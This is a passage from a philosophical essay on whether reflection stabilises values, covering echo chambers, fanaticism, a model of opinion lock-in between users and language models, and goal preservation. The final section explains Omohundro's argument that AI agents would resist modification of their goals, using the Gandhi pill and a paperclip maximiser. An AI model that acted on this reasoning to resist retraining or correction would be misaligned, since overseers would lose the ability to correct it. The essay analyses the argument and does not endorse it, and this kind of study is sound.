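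Investigating from the inside may not help either. Members of an online forum believed that leading Democrats were running a child-trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. One member, Edgar Welch, went there with an assault rifle, found no captive children, and surrendered to the police. Other members concluded that he was a paid actor. If members trust only people who share their core beliefs, anyone who discovers that a core belief is false will lose their trust by reporting it.

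### Whether a warning should work

In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) named the general technique of telling people in advance what opponents will say while asserting the opposite. For example, in 2015 the television commentator Bill O'Reilly told viewers that wages had fallen under President Obama. He said Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were automation and the high cost of doing business. Viewers who later heard Obama's explanation had already been told it was wrong.

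Begby thinks it can be rational to respond as the speaker hopes. If you have good reason to take someone's word on a subject, you presumably also have reason to think he has weighed the evidence properly, including evidence you haven't seen yet. When he mentions the opposing view, he lets you know he has taken it into account. You then expect to come across that view, so it shouldn't move you much when you do.

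Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning should itself lower your trust in the speaker. If a stranger tells you that it is two o'clock, you believe her. If she adds that other people may tell you it is four, you should at once be less sure, because you have learned that people disagree with her. When you later meet someone who says it is four, you needn't change your mind again, since you have already adjusted for the disagreement.

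If Butzer is right, the follower should have lowered her confidence in the creed to 0.37 when she learned that outsiders all deny it, unless she had independent reason to think they would deny it even if it were true. The story about ghosts controlling everyone would explain the denials, but adding it to the creed makes the creed less probable, as with a cover-up.

Butzer accepts that a law professor's warning can entitle you to ignore what a man in a bar says about a Supreme Court decision. But this is because the professor is an expert, and you could have ignored the man without any warning. Kelly, who imagined the two equally reliable authorities, objects that if each warned you against the other, your opinion would depend on which one you met first. Begby concedes this case but maintains that Smith's warning about Jones can work when you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing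 about Jones. Butzer answers that learning that Jones disagrees should still lower your confidence, if only slightly.

Butzer seems right that the warning does little by itself. But this mainly protects people who don't already strongly trust the speaker. Many members of echo chambers do have that trust, and some of them acquired it reasonably.

### The careful believer

Nguyen imagines a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber that included her parents, relatives and teachers. A child has to trust somebody, and it was reasonable for her to trust them. When she meets the wider world, she is curious and energetic. She seeks out new sources, investigates supposed experts, and rejects those who seem dishonest given what she already believes. Outsiders behave as her theories predict. If she examined her habits of thought, she would probably be pleased with them.

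Unlike the younger brother, who kept his cousin's letters in a drawer, she would read every letter, look up the writer and consider whether to believe him. She hasn't resolved to ignore anything, and would change her mind if people she had reason to trust gave her evidence against her beliefs. But she has learned to distrust everyone who might give her such evidence. A person can therefore reason carefully and sincerely and still be stuck, so an open mind is not enough to complete reflection.

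The conclusions of someone raised in an echo chamber, like a dogmatist's, depend on the order in which she met the evidence. If she had grown up elsewhere and come across her parents' community at sixteen, she would probably have found its beliefs absurd. Scrutinizing some people more than others can have a similar effect, but she may be examining everyone equally carefully by the standards she has.

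The problem may be worse for values. We can check whether engineers know their job by seeing whether their bridges stand up. Nguyen suggests that morality might be what he calls a cognitive island, a subject in which we have no empirical test of whether a supposed expert is one. Someone looking for moral advice may then have to judge the advisers by her own moral opinions, and if so, she will tend to choose those who share her mistakes. She could build an echo chamber this way without anyone meaning to deceive her.

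### Starting again

Nguyen proposes a social-epistemic reboot as the way out. The teenager would suspend all her beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by trusting everyone's word equally at first. Reconsidering her beliefs one at a time wouldn't be enough, because she would judge each one by other beliefs she got from the same people.

Descartes also wanted to start over because of falsehoods he had learned as a child, but he resolved to accept only what was certain. Nguyen thinks this is hopeless, since nobody can learn much without relying on other people. Nguyen's rebooter starts by trusting everyone tentatively, as a newborn might, and withdraws her trust when she finds a reason to.

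Nguyen admits that this may be psychologically impossible. Members of an echo chamber also have little reason to try it, because they can already explain everything they hear. But Nguyen thinks something close to it happened to Derek Black, who had a neo-Nazi father and became a teenage star of white nationalist radio. At college, nearly everyone shunned Black. Then Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Stevenson was unfailingly kind and slowly earned Black's trust. Black eventually abandoned the whole outlook and spent years building another, exploring Arabic literature, rap, the mainstream news and much else. Black later became a public opponent of neo-Nazism.

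In this case, trust in one outsider came before the reboot and gave Black a reason to attempt it. The dinners were evidence even though they were not arguments about race. Someone who believes that Jews are enemies should reconsider when a Jewish person is patiently generous for no apparent gain. But kindness is not a reliable guide to whom to trust, since a cult recruiter may also be a charming host. We also can't infer from one success how many other people would have gone to the dinners and kept their beliefs.

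The reboot creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to find a person's real values by extending her reflection. Suppose we simulate the teenager thinking for a thousand years, starting from her present values and her present trust. She could read every book, but she would think liars wrote most of them, and her values might settle within a week and never change again. A longer simulation would mostly give her more chances to see outsiders behave as she predicted. Talking with ten copies of herself wouldn't help much, because all ten would start out distrusting the same people.

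We could instead reboot her at the start of the simulation, but she would probably refuse if asked beforehand. She might be grateful afterwards, but so might a victim of brainwashing.

A reboot also discards trust and distrust that were well founded. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany was right to regard most people around her as corrupt and hostile to the truth. If she had rebooted in Berlin in 1936 and trusted everyone equally, most of the people she heard would have favored the regime. The reboot would have removed the influence of the people she met first, but left her open to the influence of whoever surrounded her when she started again. In a simulation, somebody would have to choose those surroundings, and the choice might determine her values.

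### Distrust as a defence

The German example supports the view that it can be sensible to be in an echo chamber. *What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) reports that philosophers disagree about this. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, Begby (2022) gives what he calls a rationalizing account. Nobody can check everything, so we all need peers, people whose judgment we treat as roughly as good as our own, and we have to use what we already believe to choose them. If a woman is fairly confident about gun control, people who agree with her will seem better informed than people who don't. Their agreement then makes her more confident. Those who disagree with her about everything may come to seem "anti-peers", whose opinions are evidence for the opposite.

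Suppose someone is 60% sure that a new tax is a good idea and thinks that a certain party is right about such questions only 30% of the time. If the party opposes the tax, she should become about 78% sure that it is good. The arithmetic is correct, but she judged the party's record by her own answers. Its supporters could judge her side by their answers and reach the same 30%, and then each side would become more confident whenever the other disagreed.

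Begby accepts that this is bad for public debate. He argues that where debate is hostile and full of deception, an individual may still do best to rely on people who share her values. Relying only on herself wouldn't make the debate less hostile.

Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, thinks we all live in echo chambers, because we all decide whom to believe partly by looking for signs of competence and shared values. He also argues that two of the alarming effects conflict. If members ignore outsiders' denials because they expected them, they should ignore one another's agreement for the same reason, so their confidence shouldn't climb indefinitely. This is a good objection to runaway confidence, provided members realise how predictable their friends' agreement is. It does less to address the worry that members get stuck, since a belief that stays at 0.9 confidence whatever outsiders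 say is already a problem.

Levy concludes that we should improve the evidence people receive, especially evidence about who is reliable, instead of trying to make people more rational. Napolitano's *Echo Chambers* notes that there seems to be something circular about dismissing witnesses because they disagree with you, and that defending this as rational seems to require contentious assumptions about how far rationality is subjective. But we don't need to settle whether it is rational in order to test for stability. If Begby and Levy are right, members of two opposed echo chambers can both be rational and immovable, so responding rationally to one's evidence is not enough to show that one's reflection is complete.

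Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air*, object that the usual definitions of an echo chamber, including Nguyen's, apply to almost every group, and that people with limited time and knowledge need many such groups to get by. Doctors, for example, trust one another much more than they trust faith healers, and anyone who wants to join them has to accept much of what justifies this difference in trust. Doctors therefore seem to count as an echo chamber under these definitions.

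If the objection is right, knowing that someone is in an echo chamber tells us little about whether her values are stable for good reasons. We also need to know what would change her mind about an outsider. The doctors distrust faith healers because of the healers' results, and would presumably take an interest if a healer's patients did well in a careful trial. The cult's followers distrust outsiders simply for being outsiders, so no record of honesty or success would change their minds.

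Nguyen's account may also put too much weight on members' beliefs about who is reliable. People often distrust those they dislike, and the dislike may come first. If so, a member who learned that outsiders are usually honest might still distrust them. This would fit Black's story, in which dinner invitations seem to have changed Black's mind after public condemnation had not.

### How common echo chambers are

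It is unclear how many people live in echo chambers. In *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review for the Reuters Institute, Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022) concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume. They found no support for the idea that algorithms seal users into "filter bubbles", and mixed evidence on whether news and media use makes people more polarised.

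Nguyen has a partial reply to findings of this kind. Some researchers have argued that echo chambers don't exist because liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites. Nguyen answers that this is evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, since people can read a newspaper every day without trusting it. The reply is fair, but it also means that studies of what people read can't show that echo chambers are common. To show that, researchers would have to measure whom people trust and why. Some conspiracy believers gave ground to a chatbot, which suggests that many people with strange beliefs can still be reached, though it may have helped that nobody had warned them about chatbots.

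### Feedback between people and language models

In Nguyen's examples, somebody teaches the members of an echo chamber to distrust outsiders. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how a group without a leader could get stuck in its beliefs through too much trust. People tell a language model what they think, developers train the model on what people say, and the model gives users their own opinions back, which they mistake for an independent view.

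In the mathematical version, many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every user makes a fresh and honest measurement and combines it with the opinion of an AI adviser. The adviser forms its opinion by combining what the users think. The users don't realise that their own earlier opinions are part of its advice, so they count the same evidence again each time. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the adviser's. The group gets stuck if

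n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so an opinion's weight quadruples each time it travels from the users to the adviser and back. After ten round trips its weight is about a million times greater, while new measurements keep arriving at a steady rate. The random errors in the earliest measurements therefore outweigh everything the users observe later. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group is certain not to converge on the truth, and that otherwise it is certain to do so. Levy's argument doesn't rule this out, because these users don't know that they should have expected the adviser to agree with them.

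The threshold is low for a large group, but people may give each member less weight as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the adviser learns from other sources.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One was whether people would remember Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by staying on the Supreme Court. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and the simulated people revised their views. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one extreme. On Ginsburg, they started balanced around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended near 0.9. Simple averaging would have left them in the middle, so the model's own leanings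 may explain part of the result. The simulated people also never received any new facts, which might have pulled their opinions apart again.

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in messages that 167,062 people sent to ChatGPT over a year. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the service switched to a newer version of a model, as one would expect if training models on users' opinions narrows those opinions. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

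Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates. Users may also have narrowed what they asked about as they learned what the chatbot was good at, without becoming more fixed in their opinions.

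## Fanaticism and the refusal to reflect

The users in the mathematical model of chatbots get stuck by accident. They keep measuring honestly and would presumably be annoyed to discover that the group had stopped learning, whereas a fanatic might be proud of refusing to learn. Some creeds include the rule that a good person never reconsiders the creed, so a believer who tried to improve himself by his own standards might become more fanatical.

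Fanaticism here means certainty about a cause joined to hostility to outsiders and readiness to use extreme means. (Decision theorists use the word for something unrelated, a willingness to stake everything on tiny chances of enormous value.)

### What makes someone a fanatic

In the late 1870s Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in a Massachusetts village, came to believe that God was sending him messages. One night he concluded that God was testing him as he had tested Abraham, and he killed his daughter with a knife. He told his fellow Adventists that she would rise on the third day. When she didn't, he was untroubled, reasoning that "day" in scripture can mean a period of any length.

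Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, takes this case from an 1880 medical journal and points out how limited Freeman's irrationality was. He was calm, and his remark about the word "day" was a respectable interpretation of the Bible. Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant thought people like him suffer from a failure of reason. On their account, a fanatic is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, refuses to expose it to criticism, and claims a justification for it beyond reason, such as a revelation. Katsafanas replies that this describes a much wider class of people, whom he calls true believers. A peaceful and tolerant pope who treats the core of his faith as non-negotiable could meet all three conditions, but few people would call him a fanatic.

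Katsafanas thinks a true believer becomes a fanatic by holding a sacred value in a particular way. A sacred value is one that he won't compromise, question or weigh against anything else. The fanatic's psychological stability depends on treating the value as sacred, and he identifies with a group that shares it. He also believes that the value loses its standing when other people reject it. For example, some opponents of same-sex marriage believe that it makes traditional marriage less sacred, even if just as many traditional marriages take place. The fanatic therefore sees dissent as a threat to himself, which disposes him to violence.

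Cassam (2021), in *Fanaticism*, starts from R. M. Hare's example of a fanatical Nazi who is asked what should happen if he turned out to be a Jew, and answers that he should be killed too. On Cassam's account, fanatics are willing to sacrifice themselves and trample on others for perverted ideals. They regard every compromise as rotten, and they won't think critically about their ideals because they wrongly believe that nobody could reasonably doubt them.

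*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay about the harm fanatics might do in the distant future, gives a simpler account. It lists three features of fanaticism: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Each is a matter of degree, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the others.

Cassam and the essay both treat a closed mind as part of fanaticism. Katsafanas agrees that fanatics have closed minds but thinks some peaceful people's minds are just as closed. If he is right, a test of stability has to catch these true believers as well as fanatics. The tolerant pope's values are a spurious fixed point if he refuses to question them, however pleasant he is. (Katsafanas bases the example on Pope Francis, but admits that Francis may only have meant that nobody can reject certain teachings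 and remain a Catholic. Someone who thinks this can still doubt the teachings.) The test shouldn't include Cassam's reference to perverted ideals, because it would then miss the man who opposes slavery only because his parents taught him never to question them.

Katsafanas offers an explanation of why a closed mind stays closed. He compares two husbands who think their wives are unfaithful, one because of the evidence and the other because he is jealous. Both may be right, but the jealous husband would probably keep believing it even if the evidence disappeared. Similarly, one person may hold a sacred value for good reasons, while another holds it because he can't bear to be without it. Katsafanas admits that it is hard to tell which is true of a particular person.

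### Strong convictions and terrible ones

Martin Luther King firmly held views that were radical for his time. In *Extremism*, Cassam (2022) recalls King's remark that the question is not whether we will be extremists but what kind. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites King as someone who was not a fanatic, because he was open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

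The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison is a harder case, since radical abolitionists proudly accepted the label "fanatic". He demanded that every slave be freed immediately and without conditions. Cassam argues that he was a radical but not a fanatic. Drawing on a study by Aileen Kraditor, Cassam says Garrison admitted when he was unsure, invited discussion that might change his mind, and welcomed abolitionists of every religion and party. Even his refusal to moderate his demand was partly tactical, because people who wanted to compromise with him would then have to concede more.

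This is good evidence that Garrison was open-minded about many things, but weaker evidence that he would have reconsidered whether slavery was wrong, which is the conviction that matters here. His refusal to compromise doesn't settle the question either. In another paper, Cassam (2021) discusses the idea that some issues, such as votes for women, leave no room for compromise. A suffragette could reject every offer short of equal votes and still listen carefully to her opponents' arguments.

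*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* uses the term "Bayesian Nazi" for someone who has Nazi views but isn't absolutely certain of them, and who would change his mind if enough evidence went against him. His convictions are terrible, but he has an open mind, as King did despite his strong convictions. So we can't tell from the strength or content of a view whether the person who holds it would reconsider it.

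The Bayesian Nazi might keep his values, though. The rules of probability govern his beliefs about race, but his hatred of Jews may not depend on those beliefs. If it doesn't, he could accept that his racial theory was refuted and still want what he wanted before. He would then resemble the ideally coherent Caligula, whose problem was his values rather than how he handled evidence.

### Constancy as part of the creed

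A conspiracy theorist explains away the evidence against him, and a member of an echo chamber distrusts the people who offer it. Both could agree that people should change their minds when they meet good evidence, but they think they haven't met any. A fanatic may reject that principle, at least for his own creed. Rudolf Hess declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge taught that their organization could not make mistakes. Nazis also swore to obey until death, which meant promising to obey whatever they later came to think.

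Cassam says that fanatics regard doubts about their ideals as corrosive and immoral. To a fanatic, then, an objection is harmful even before anyone has considered whether it is right. Daniel's elders told him that his doubts came from the devil, but he could still wonder whether that was true. If they had also taught him that faithful people don't wonder about such things, just asking would have counted as a failure of faith.

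According to Katsafanas, psychologists who study sacred values have found that people feel polluted and want to atone after merely considering trading a sacred value against an ordinary one. *Fear, fanaticism, and fragile identities* (2023) describes the fanatic's hostility to dissent as directed at outsiders, at members of his own group, and at himself if he starts to doubt.

In the notation used for fixed points, a fanatic's values v include wanting R(v, e) = v for every e, where R is the process by which he reflects. An ordinary believer's values may happen to survive reflection, but the fanatic tries to make his survive, and he thinks he has reflected well if nothing has changed. So he will easily pass a test based only on whether his values are stable and whether he approves of how they became stable.

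Constancy isn't always fanatical. A married woman needn't reconsider her marriage whenever she meets someone attractive. She is being loyal to a husband who would otherwise be hurt, and she would still see a reason to leave if he beat her. It can also be sensible to postpone doubts, though a fanatic treats every time as the wrong time to consider them. A member of a resistance movement shouldn't reconsider her politics on the night the police are interrogating her, but she can do it the following week.

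Katsafanas's later book, *Philosophy of Devotion*, explores how to be wholeheartedly devoted to something while remaining flexible and open. One suggestion is to treat one's central commitments as not yet fully worked out. A woman could then give her life to justice while repeatedly changing her mind about what justice requires. This seems a good way to combine devotion with reflection, but it needs some limit, because Freeman also kept his faith by deciding that he hadn't yet understood the word "day".

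### Idealizing a fanatic

If fanatics value constancy, improving their preferences may not change them much. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues for this by considering what a fanatic would want if he knew more, reflected more and were more the person he wished he were. It gives three reasons for thinking that the result might still be terrible:

1. Fanatics often seem to want vindication more than discovery. When the world conflicts with their beliefs, they try to change the world. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.
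2. Many fanatics reject the idea that knowing more should change their beliefs. If a book contains the word of God, nothing they learn could improve on it.
3. The people they wish they were may be more devout and more unwavering, not more reflective or humble.

The essay then imagines that in 2040 the ruler of a theocratic state obtains a superintelligent AI that acts on his idealized preferences. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people, sponsored terrorists, and allowed his men to rape female prisoners before executing them, to ensure the women's damnation. Judging by his life, he values enforcing his religion above everything else and cares little about finding out whether it is true. He would also find the truth unbearable, because he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been mostly right. The essay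 raises the possibility that an AI with his interests at heart would try to spare him this by reshaping the world to fit his beliefs.

The ruler's pain at learning the truth is a reason not to tell him, but it isn't evidence that he would still be a fanatic if he knew. In Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond, a machine could work out that an informed Fred would want box B without telling the actual Fred anything. It could work out what an informed ruler would want in the same way. At most, the ruler's pain suggests that he wouldn't choose to have his values idealized by learning the truth. This is the old problem of who chooses the procedure, since a ruler who chooses it himself can protect his ignorance forever.

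His past choices are also weaker evidence than they look, because he made all of them believing that God approved. Similarly, the man with the robot puppy spent every weekend trying to make it happy, but we don't conclude that he would want to continue if he knew it was a robot.

### Whether the creed depends on facts

Most fanatical creeds make factual claims. Nazi race theory is demonstrably false, as Cassam says. The ruler believes that God revealed certain laws and that what his men do to a prisoner can send her to hell. If these beliefs are false, he has made a mistake like the puppy owner's but much worse, and he would probably want very different things if he learned the truth.

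The argument that the fanatic would reject new knowledge depends on what "knowing more" means. If it means giving him evidence and seeing how he responds, he can dismiss it all, as he does now. But we could suppose that he already has true beliefs and ask what he would want. His refusal to learn can't protect him in this case, because he would already know what he refuses to learn.

This makes idealization look more promising, but the ruler has spent his life dismissing criticism, so he wouldn't keep his new beliefs for long unless we also changed how he thinks. The result may be a reasonable person, but it is less clear that we would have found out what the ruler really values and not just replaced him with someone better.

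Some of his values might also outlast the beliefs that produced them. He may have hated heretics for so long that he would go on hating them after losing his faith. Hare's Nazi seems to be like this already, since he is prepared to die for his ideal himself. Katsafanas thinks fanatics often care less about the content of their creed than about having something they can treat as beyond question. If so, a fanatic who lost one creed might look for another.

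In a footnote, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* allows that somebody might design a way of learning that doesn't favour the fanatic's existing beliefs. Some fanatics might even agree to it if told that more knowledge can only vindicate them, provided they are right. A believer who is sure of his creed should expect to lose nothing by looking. If he still refuses, he may be less sure than he claims, or he may value not looking for its own sake. If he accepts, he could still explain away whatever he finds.

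Yudkowsky was more hopeful. According to the essay, he suggested that terrorists capable of building a safe superintelligence would probably need enough humility to see that they shouldn't just give it a list of commandments. The essay replies that terrorists could steal the technology, and that fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming any wiser. It seems right that we can't count on fanatics to reform themselves on the way to power, but the reply doesn't settle what they would want if they were fully informed.

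### Whether zealots want to be more zealous

Fanatics often say that they wish their faith were stronger, but this is poor evidence of what they want if their friends punish doubt. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that members of such groups try to outdo each other with ever more extreme views, and that many followers are conformists or cynical opportunists. It also cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believed in feng shui, which fits poorly with the Marxist materialism that the party professes.

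Now suppose that a zealot is sincere. He probably wants more zeal because he thinks God demands it, so this wish depends on the same factual belief as the rest of his creed. What he would end up wanting may then depend on which improvement comes first:

- If he first learns that God demands no such thing, he loses his reason for wanting more zeal, and he can go on to reflect without it.
- If he first becomes the person he wishes he were, he becomes more zealous, and then dismisses the evidence more firmly than he would have before.

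Yudkowsky's phrase includes both knowing more and being more the people we wished we were, but it doesn't specify which comes first. It seems sensible to put knowledge first, since we began idealizing people's wants in order to correct for their ignorance. The zealot can object that this ordering is our choice and not his.

It is too easy to decide that the fanatic, beneath his disagreeable wishes, really wants something gentler. A missionary could say with equal confidence that every atheist is really looking for God. The essay does describe many followers of fanatical movements as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty in a disappointing world. If they want these things more than they want the creed, they might be happy to find them elsewhere.

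One might instead look at what people give up when their wishes conflict. But dying for a cause doesn't always show that a fanatic cares about it more than anything else. Interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest that many of them literally believed in heaven and hell. A man who expects to wake up in paradise might not give up his life for the cause if he thought death was the end.

### People who leave

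Some fanatics change their minds with far less information than an idealized person would have. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that many can reform, but offers no study of how often they do. Derek Black left white nationalism after making friends outside it. Aimen Dean, whose memoir the essay cites for another purpose, joined a strict Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s. The group banned *The Smurfs* as a Western plot and later funnelled members into al-Qaeda. Dean joined al-Qaeda, but turned against it and spied on it for Britain.

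Dean says his doubts grew after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998 and killed many bystanders. He looked up the medieval ruling that was supposed to justify this and found that it dealt with a very different situation. He still cared about religious authority when he reached this conclusion, and took it seriously enough to check the reference. People who believe they must obey a text have a reason to read it, and reading it can undermine the authority of whoever has been interpreting it for them.

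These cases are good evidence that reflection can reform some fanatics, but they don't show how many. People who leave may have been less closed-minded than those who stay, and they are more likely to write memoirs about changing their minds. People can also leave a movement without reconsidering its values. The Ku Klux Klan had between three and five million members in the 1920s and has a few thousand now, but many of those who left may only have lost interest.

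A person can also leave one fanatical creed for another. Katsafanas describes Devon Arthurs, a neo-Nazi who had recently converted to Islam when police arrested him in 2017 for murdering his two neo-Nazi roommates. Arthurs said he was retaliating because neo-Nazis encourage violence against Muslims. If we judged open-mindedness only by whether a person's values can change, we would have to count him as open-minded.

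### How many people reject evidence

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that between 500 million and a billion people are ideological fanatics. The estimate relies mainly on surveys of support for ideological violence, so it doesn't measure how many people have closed minds. Someone can support violence and still be open to persuasion, as the essay's Bayesian Nazi might be.

More relevantly, the essay also says that around 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should be based on evidence, citing a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. A footnote describes a milder finding, that about 19% of participants scored below the midpoint on a scale of open-minded thinking. This means that on average they leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Some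 of them may have objected to the word "always", as might the elder brother, who leaves his cousin's tenth letter unopened.

The essay also reports figures from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's attitudes. About 30% of Americans say they would stick with their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. In the survey's 2017–2022 round, over 50% of people in Iran and over 90% in Pakistan agreed that religion is always right when the two conflict, and that their own religion is the only acceptable one. These answers sound much more like a policy of ignoring counterevidence. But some respondents may think they have good reasons to trust their religion more than scientists, and would listen to an argument that those reasons were bad. And where criticizing religion is dangerous, some people won't tell an interviewer what they think.

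The essay's most striking numbers measure attitudes to punishment. Its survey covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, and also said in separate answers that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. Respondents weren't asked whether anything could change their minds, and some might have backed down after a short conversation.

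One survey item relevant to closed-mindedness asked whether some people, texts or traditions are always correct and should never be doubted. People who agreed were somewhat more likely to want hell created, but the correlation was about 0.32, so one answer accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. To find out how closed-minded these people were, researchers would have to give them good arguments against their views, as Costello and his colleagues did with conspiracy theorists.

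## Why an agent may protect its goals from reflection

A fanatic may refuse to reconsider his creed because he thinks constancy is a virtue. But an agent can have a reason to avoid reflection even if it doesn't value constancy, has no false beliefs and doesn't distrust outsiders.

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi believes the pill would work, and knows that he would be glad afterwards if he took it. He still refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and expects that he would kill people after taking it. People usually credit this example to Yudkowsky. *Preference stability*, an online article that retells it, applies the same reasoning to a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. By default, the machine would refuse to turn itself into one that doesn't aim to produce paperclips, because there would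 then be fewer paperclips.

Gandhi and the machine both have a motive for goal preservation, which means keeping one's present goals because changed goals would serve them worse.

### The argument step by step

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their goals from modification. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

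1. An agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its present goals best.
2. Changing its goals, or letting someone else change them, is one of the things it can choose.
3. If its goals changed, it would spend its future pursuing the new ones, and this would usually serve its present goals worse.
4. So it will usually choose to keep its present goals.

An agent can judge a change to its goals only by the goals it has when it decides. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible resists anyone who tries to make it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The robot might enjoy checkers once it had the new goal, but that gives it no reason to accept the change now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), an arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, so the agent then works against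 everything it used to care about.

Omohundro calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. *Preference stability* points out that a less capable agent might want to keep its goals without knowing which changes to itself would preserve them. The argument fits people less well than it fits the chess robot, because most people have many conflicting goals and some people want their goals to be good.

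Agents can also have reasons to accept new goals. Omohundro suggests that a machine that had run out of money might let an advertiser pay it to start promoting his products. A defeated military machine might accept a change that preserved some of its goals if the alternative was destruction. Omohundro also credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might acquire a taste for revenge and show it to its enemies to deter them from attacking. A commenter on a LessWrong post by erratio imagines Alex, who paints well but only wants more good music to exist, and Beth, who composes well but only wants more good paintings to exist. If they swapped goals, Alex would start painting and Beth would start composing, so each would get what they originally wanted.

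In all these cases the agent gives up a goal because doing so serves that same goal. Nobody has given Alex a reason to believe music matters less than he thought. An agent can therefore change its goals, perhaps several times, without ever being open to criticism of them.

Unlike the younger brother, who didn't know what was in his cousin's letters, Gandhi knows everything relevant about the pill. Even if we required him to trust reliable people, update his beliefs correctly and look at all the evidence, he could comply and still refuse the pill.

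### Why facts are usually welcome

An agent that wants to keep its goals still has good reason to learn facts. Gandhi would like to know which kinds of protest tend to turn violent, so he could avoid them. Good's theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with dogmatism, makes this precise. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931.

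Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. You gain a dollar if he wins and lose a dollar if he doesn't. Before deciding whether to bet, you can listen to a tipster for free. You expect the tipster to forecast a win half the time. You think Red Rum has an 80% chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win, and a 30% chance otherwise. Without the tip, you put his chance of winning at 55%, so a bet is worth 10 cents on average. If you listen, you can bet only when the forecast is good. Those bets are worth 60 cents on average and you make them half the time, so listening raises your average gain from 10 cents to 30 cents.

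In general, let u(a, h) be how good action a is, by the agent's goals, if hypothesis h is true. Let e be a possible piece of evidence. Then:

value of acting now = max over a of Σ P(h) × u(a, h)

value of looking first = Σ P(e) × [max over a of Σ P(h | e) × u(a, h)]

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the agent can still do what it would have done without looking, and sometimes it can do better. Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximize total income will do at least as well by choosing the best tax system for each state as by choosing one system for the whole country.

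The theorem has exceptions even for agents with fixed goals. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. You can see where it points only to within one position either way. Somebody offers you two bets, one that the number is odd and one that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. If the hand points at 53, a glance leaves you with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look. (This depends on a disputed claim, which is that you can have this evidence without being able to tell exactly what your evidence is.)

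Good's theorem also assumes that the agent's goals stay the same, which is why the same u appears in both formulas. Suppose the tipster is as accurate as before but belongs to a sect that thinks money is corrupting, and that anyone who listens to him ends up wanting to lose as much as possible. After hearing him, you would bet on Red Rum only when he forecast a defeat. These bets lose 40 cents on average and you would make them half the time, so by your present standards listening would cost you 20 cents on average.

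### A gamble on reflection

Ana wants to restore wetlands. If she starts now, she expects to restore 60 hectares in her lifetime. If she first spent a year reading and thinking, she would learn to choose better sites and would expect to restore 80. But she might also conclude during that year that wetlands don't matter much in themselves, and then she would devote herself to something else and restore only 10.

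Let p be the chance that her goal changes. If she judges the outcome only by hectares of wetland, the year of reflection is worth

80 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 80 − 70p

This is more than 60 only if p is less than 2/7, or about 29%. If the chance of a change is 10%, she expects 73 hectares and should take the year. If it is 40%, she expects 52 and should start digging.

The limit depends on what she could learn about how to reach her goal. If the year taught her nothing about choosing sites, she would restore 60 hectares if she kept her goal and 10 if she lost it, so she should refuse if there was any chance that her goal would change. Reflecting only on what to want gives a goal-preserving agent no benefit to offset that risk. The limit also depends on the size of the change. If her new goal still led her to restore 50 hectares, she could accept up to a two-thirds chance of changing goals.

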